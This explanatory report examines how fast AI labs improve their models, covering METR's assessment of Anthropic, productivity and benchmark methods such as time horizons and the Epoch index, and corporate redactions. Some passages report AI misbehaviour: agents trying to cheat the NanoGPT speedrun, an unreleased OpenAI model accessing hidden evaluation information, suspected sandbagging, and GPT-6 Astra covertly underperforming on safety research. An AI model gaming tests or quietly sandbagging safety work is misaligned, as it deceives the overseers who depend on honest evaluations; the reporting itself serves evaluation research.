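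### Catching up, hiring and spending

Part of Anthropic's fast year may have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, Lorica reports. The lower figure does not measure Anthropic's own pace, because it includes companies that may use AI less effectively. It also probably omits those companies' unreleased models. If catching up was the main cause of the fast year, Anthropic's progress should soon slow, because it is now among the leaders.

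The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that greater inputs explain much of the acceleration. AI research uses people, money and computing power, and a company with more of all three should make more progress even if its researchers are no more productive. But this explains an acceleration only if the inputs have grown faster than before. If staff and compute keep doubling every year, progress should continue at about the same rate.

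There is some evidence that inputs grew faster. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that money can go into research. dprkay points out that 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor in the acceleration, and the other put it among the top two.

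METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, because a company can hire more people and buy more chips for experiments without its training runs growing any faster. METR did look at staffing and still gave AI most of the credit, but the public cannot check how it weighed the two. If a company doubles its progress by running thousands of AI research agents at enormous expense, AI and greater inputs are each part of the explanation, because the computing power that runs the agents is itself a greater input.

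### What OpenAI has reported about its own researchers

OpenAI has published more about how its staff use agents than about how much faster its models improve as a result. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, reports that the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, reports a median of $2,400 a day.

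Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. They did not necessarily do three times as much work as people, because an agent may spend hours on something a researcher would finish quickly or never start. Researchers also often had to step in to keep agents on course, even on tasks that eventually succeeded.

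The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Technical support provides more specific evidence. Agents became so good at finding faults in the company's research software that fewer people asked colleagues for help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

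OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing, and agents provided much more technical help and monitoring of training runs than before. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. OpenAI was training GPT-6 Astra during these months, so people probably chose the main directions for that model, though agents may have suggested some of the ideas. OpenAI has since credited AI with meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

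This evidence shows that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents and that agents save them real work. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because running time, spending and code measure activity rather than progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the tasks that agents do badly will take up more of the researchers' time and become bottlenecks.

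### Why a faster researcher does not make an equally faster company

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 hours, but the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours and is finished 1.56 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so it could be finished at most 1.67 times as fast.

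In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *g*, the whole becomes faster by

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*).

The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure employees had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the 12-fold gain applies to 40% of their work and the rest is no faster, their work overall is only 1.58 times as fast, or 3.75 times as fast if the gain applies to 80%.

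The reported gains may also be wrong. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into answering them. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps now, because those programmers had little experience with AI tools and the tools have improved enormously since.

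AI can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. In METR's survey of AI use, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would never have done by hand. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken a researcher five hours, the task went 30 times faster, but the chart may have been worth only ten minutes of the researcher's time.

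Time savings also vary widely between individual tasks. In a February 2026 analysis, METR examined 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It used another model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. They apply only to work for which the staff chose to use the agent, and people tend to choose tasks that agents do well.

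Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition of the gain. Under this definition, AI has made Anthropic's technical staff four times as fast if the company would be equally happy for them to have no AI but do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI met this standard in the spring, when Anthropic's employees were reporting fourfold gains. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year.

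### Estimating the gain from merged code

One way to estimate the gain without asking researchers is to measure how much code they produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each contributor added about eight times as much code a day to the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

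Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold rise would imply. He used a standard formula from economics,

*Y* = *c*ᵝ × *o*¹⁻ᵝ,

where *Y* is research output, *c* is the amount of code, *o* is the amount of everything else and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is one half and the other work stays the same, output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times.

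This is more than the twofold limit from the bottleneck calculation, which applies if half the work stays at its old speed. That calculation assumes every project needs a fixed mix of code and other work, whereas Kwa's formula assumes researchers can replace some of one with the other. For example, they might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking carefully about which one to run. The eightfold rise is a sign that they do this, because with a fixed mix they would have had no use for more than twice as much code.

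Kwa's result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a plausible range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. It fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 when he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. His central estimate is about 2.5.

The biggest uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same task, which is near the middle of that range, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and research output rises by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also produce a lot of barely useful code because it has become easy to do so. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

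Kwa estimates the speed of the company's research as a whole from its researchers' output, using a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula includes compute because researchers have to test their ideas, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run on the available chips. If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast.

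The models then improve by less than that, because part of their progress comes from larger training runs. The last column of this table again assumes that compute and research each accounted for half of the earlier progress, and that compute's contribution has not changed.

| Gain in researchers' output | Speed of research | Speed at which models improve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66× | 1.33× |
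| 2.83× (eightfold code, simple formula) | 1.77× | 1.39× |
| 4× (staff survey, March 2026) | 2.14× | 1.57× |
| 12× (staff polls, October 2026) | 3.92× | 2.46× |

Even if AI really made researchers 12 times as productive at everything they do, the models would improve only about two and a half times as fast. Kwa's estimate fits the lower part of METR's range better than its central figure of about two. But his data come from the spring, before Anthropic had Models 2 to 4, and he assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, his figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

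Better records would narrow these estimates. Kwa had to guess how researchers divided their time before AI, and he would learn more from knowing how they divide it now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how their researchers currently divide their time, and how much research spending goes on computing and how much on people. It also recommends controlled comparisons of researchers working with and without AI.

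### What agents achieve on their own

METR has also tested how well agents do research without human help, using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods suggested that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, much of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly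 $2,500.

METR then gave six models the already heavily optimised code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate of progress per dollar, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%. The longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300, while people put an estimated $250,000 worth of effort into the whole contest.

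The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but found that most were small adjustments to settings. He singled out one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 as clever. The agents tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The comparison probably somewhat understates what the agents can do. They started from code that volunteers had been improving for almost two years, while the human cost is an average that includes the early steps, when improvements were easier to find. The tested models are also out of date. METR did not test Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or any later model, and a model that wastes less money on dead ends could have a much longer expenditure horizon.

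The poor results are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace, because its researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. A person can give an agent the parts of a project it does cheaply and stop it when it starts wasting money. METR expects a person and an agent together to do better than either alone if people choose the tasks well, but in some of its earlier studies people with AI did worse than people without it. The best test would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. Such experiments are becoming harder to run, because working without AI now slows researchers down so much that many are unwilling to do it.

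## What do benchmark scores say about a model's power?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled depends mainly on benchmark scores, as do most public comparisons between models. Scores are useful for ranking models and tracking their progress, but they are a poorer guide to how much a model can do. A score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, how often the model has to succeed and how the tester runs it.

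### How a benchmark works

A benchmark consists of a set of tasks, a rule for scoring them and a procedure for running the model. Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can score, since people would take too long to grade thousands of attempts.

The scoring rule can change a result considerably. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes several rules behind the results OpenAI published with that model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. On the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, a submission with an invented citation scores zero. On AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would average 90% on single attempts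 but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, if all five attempts had to be correct.

### Why scores stop being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get almost everything right. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A far stronger model could gain only two percentage points on the first and nothing on the second. Developers then move to harder tests, whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that a top score may mean little in practice. By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark, yet they were still useless for most tasks.

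Test questions can also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. METR therefore keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it left out the public ones in a March 2026 analysis, most models' results changed by 5–10%, but the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had always succeeded on one public task that its predecessor had always failed.

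That looks suspicious, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Most of the difference came from tasks about making programs run better, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at such work in other tests. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that a few tasks can greatly affect a result.

Even if no test questions have leaked, a developer can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, as NVIDIA did with its practice questions for GPQA. Agents can also cheat during the test. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly accessed hidden information that could help it with difficult evaluations, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's reviewers look for cheating and rescore the runs where they find it, but any cheating they miss can still inflate the score.

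Finally, two scores on the same benchmark may come from different conditions. OpenAI reported GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but it ran the two models at different reasoning settings. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 60% on its 113 tasks, counting the other nine as failures would lower its score to 55.6%, and counting them as full successes would raise it to 63%. That difference of more than seven points is larger than the reported gap.

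### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the ECI combines many benchmarks, it can keep measuring progress after any one of them is saturated. It uses an S-shaped curve,

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))),

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

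Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so Epoch AI estimates them by finding the values of *A*, *D* and *s* that together best reproduce a large table of scores. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Because the model has only one ability value, FrontierMath must get a higher difficulty value to account for the gap. Once the tests are on the same scale, Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests.

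Benchmark scores determine only the differences among the ability and difficulty values. If Epoch AI added 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the curve would predict the same scores. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

One point is thus a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Its effect on a score depends on the test. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and *s* = 0.2, going from 150 to 151 points would raise the expected score from 50% to 55%, while going from 170 to 171 would raise it only from 98.2% to 98.5%.

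A point can also be understood in terms of time and task length. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so one point represents about 26 days of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling in the length of tasks a model completes 80% of the time. By that rule, a one-point gain corresponds to tasks about 15% longer.

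A one-point gain does not mean that a model is 1% more capable or can do 1% more of a job, and a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80. A one-point lead is not secure either. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, but their 90% intervals mostly overlapped (159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9).

### One score for uneven abilities

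Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, set a record on the index when it came out, but Epoch AI found that it led in mathematics and not in software engineering.

A single ability value hides differences between fields. A model that is far ahead in mathematics and slightly behind in programming can get the same value as a model that is fairly good at both. How much each field counts depends on the available benchmarks, which are weighted towards subjects with easily checked answers. Someone choosing a model for programming would do better to look at programming tests.

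### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces the abstract points of an index with human working time. Few measurements of AI have had so much influence. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes a chart that investors study closely and on which AI companies try to outdo each other. METR produces each result in five steps:

1. It collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.
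2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
3. It connects the model to tools and has it try each task several times.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the tasks.
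5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up.

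Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for the models that marked each stage:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

METR's time horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable results above that length.

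METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include new tasks that are much longer or more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job that the older, automatically scored tasks left out.

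### What the success threshold changes

In December 2025, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

Solving the equation for *t* gives the time horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

When *p* is 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so 27/289, or about 0.093, must equal (1/4)^(1/*β*). This makes *β* about 0.58. When *p* is 95%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/19, and (1/19)^(1/*β*) is about 0.0065.

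| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

The same test results can support a headline figure of five hours or two minutes. The relevant figure depends on how easily the user can check the model's output and how serious a mistake would be.

The two-minute figure is an extrapolation, and it may well be too low. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat and had generally lowered its estimates of the horizons at high success rates. It also found that using other reasonable curves could double its estimates of recent models' 80% horizons.

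A single slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks, so when models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, those failures flatten the curve and stretch it towards longer tasks. METR tested this by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better performance.

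### Too few hard tasks

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. To measure a time horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model completes and many that it fails. In early 2026 none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so they gave little evidence of where Opus 4.6 would start to fail. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up.

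Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to write and to test on people. When METR expanded its collection in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Its later analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

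The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than their level. The pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The trend would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check that.

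The shortage of hard tasks affects other tests too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon ranges from eight minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

### The critics and METR's replies

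The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview's result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that 50% is a low bar and that a chart based on it does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He also objects that the tasks cover only software, so a 16-hour horizon does not show that a model can do most things a person can do in that time. He doubts, for example, that it could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. Software engineers may also oversee projects that last months or years. Marcus adds that Mythos was not far above the existing trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of test.

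METR agrees with much of this. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate a day's work, because its tasks are tidier than most jobs and the people it times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. In reply to the concern about reliability, METR says the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar, so it expects the same at higher rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

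These replies defend the trend well, but Marcus is right that the headline number shouldn't be read as a general level of ability, and the figures for Opus 4.5 show how much this matters. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that a second try will usually help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

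Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph* and doubts that we can learn anything of substance from the chart. He points out that the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize mistakes and rarely require careful use of a limited resource. He also considers the sample of people too small and unrepresentative. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. An unrepresentative sample would mostly shift the level of the horizons and would affect their growth rate less. The difficulties missing from the tasks are a bigger problem. METR itself found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam argues that the gap to real work inside AI companies is even larger.

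AI ability has no natural unit of measurement, as length has metres. Time horizons have risen steeply when plotted in hours, but the same results form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and ECI points also rise steadily. The test results don't determine whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty, so none of these plots shows the true shape of progress.

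METR ties its scale to how long tasks take people, which makes the numbers easier to interpret, but human time does not track difficulty for AI evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's approach did. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result is a reason not to treat every doubling as equal progress.

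### When a score understates ability

A model may also be able to do more than its score suggests, because the tester has not found a good way to run it. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. METR first chooses each model's tools and fixes avoidable failures on a small separate set of tasks, and later checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard interface and 99.9% with another set-up, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. The higher score better indicates what a well-built product could do, but the lower one is fairer for comparing models that all used the standard interface.

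Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is harder to correct for. A model might do this if it recognises the test and has learned that a high score has unwelcome consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and did slightly worse on some biology tests. He worries that it may have been sandbagging. The scores alone can't show whether it was, since a small drop could equally be due to chance or a side effect of training.

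*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI could detect the gap because it gave the model similar tasks under both descriptions. A benchmark that used only the safety description would have recorded 10% as the model's ability.

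## What can people outside the companies not see?

Anyone can test a model once a company has released it. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, and they rarely disclose the amount of computing power, the data or the methods they used for any of their models. Specialists lack this information too. When METR assessed Anthropic's pace in 2026, it saw far more than outsiders normally do, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version of the assessment.

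### What companies usually keep secret

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about their training data and training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

Stricter scoring may account for part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers tightened the standards for several of their 100 indicators. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, but they alone can't explain the change. If the other nine had kept an average of 58, the four newcomers would have needed to score about zero to bring the overall average down to 40.

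Some companies clearly published less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments. By contrast, AI21 Labs rose in the transparency rankings from second-to-last place in 2023 to first in 2025.

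Companies have disclosed a little more since then. OpenAI and Anthropic both published charts of pretraining loss in late 2026, and OpenAI disclosed under the EU's AI Act that GPT-6 Astra's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text. That could mean 11 trillion or 90 trillion. For a model of a given size, the rule of thumb for training compute would give an estimate about eight times higher for the larger figure than for the smaller one.

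| What companies usually withhold | What outsiders use instead | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimates from chips, spending and training time | How much of a gain came from better methods |
| Training data | Broad descriptions and rounded totals | Whether a model practised on material like the test |
| Training methods | Published recipes for open models | Whether the leading companies work the same way |
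| Results of unreleased models | Company statements and invited reviewers | How far the best models are ahead of the public ones |

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz. The public version is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

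Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some of the missing information, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anyone trying to judge whether the speed-up will continue would want it.

The details could change a reader's mind. METR's own view of the possible bottlenecks shifted several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, though METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

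Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he defends them by saying that the material is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. METR objects that the public now has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

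McCandlish's argument is strongest for training methods, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for a summary figure such as the yearly gain in efficiency, though a rival might learn even from that which stage of training deserves more money. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed evidence was of each kind. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence without showing it to competitors, although the public would still have to rely on someone else's account of it.

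METR's independence also matters if people have to trust its judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, so METR reached no conclusion about the split.

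### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey had other weaknesses, but Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which would move the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

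METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

The next risk report, in August, raised a different problem. Its public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The number mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by then, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

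METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. According to the private version, the central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

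The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure Anthropic was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

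Companies do not always remove material from outside reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covered another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. However, the review used only the risk report, so it probably contained less confidential information.

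The terms for outside reviewers were changing in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that ten days later, Anthropic announced broader access for METR. Six METR employees can now use many of Anthropic's internal systems but cannot see customer data or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need permission to publish.

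The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions are not a test of the new terms.

### Investors, regulators and securities law

KSL reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Fast progress attracts investors, but it can also alarm regulators, and crossing a threshold Anthropic set for itself would put pressure on it to take costly precautions. A company may therefore have reasons to exaggerate its progress to one audience and play it down to another. Readers can't tell which way a particular statement leans just from knowing that the company has a financial interest.

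US securities law can also discourage disclosure. It limits what a company preparing to sell shares may publish about itself outside its official offering documents, because regulators can treat publicity as an attempt to sell the shares. An exemption covers factual information that the company regularly publishes for customers, but not forecasts. Another law protects listed companies from some lawsuits over mistaken forecasts, but it does not apply to a first public offering. Lawyers may therefore advise against publishing even an honest estimate of how fast the next models will improve.

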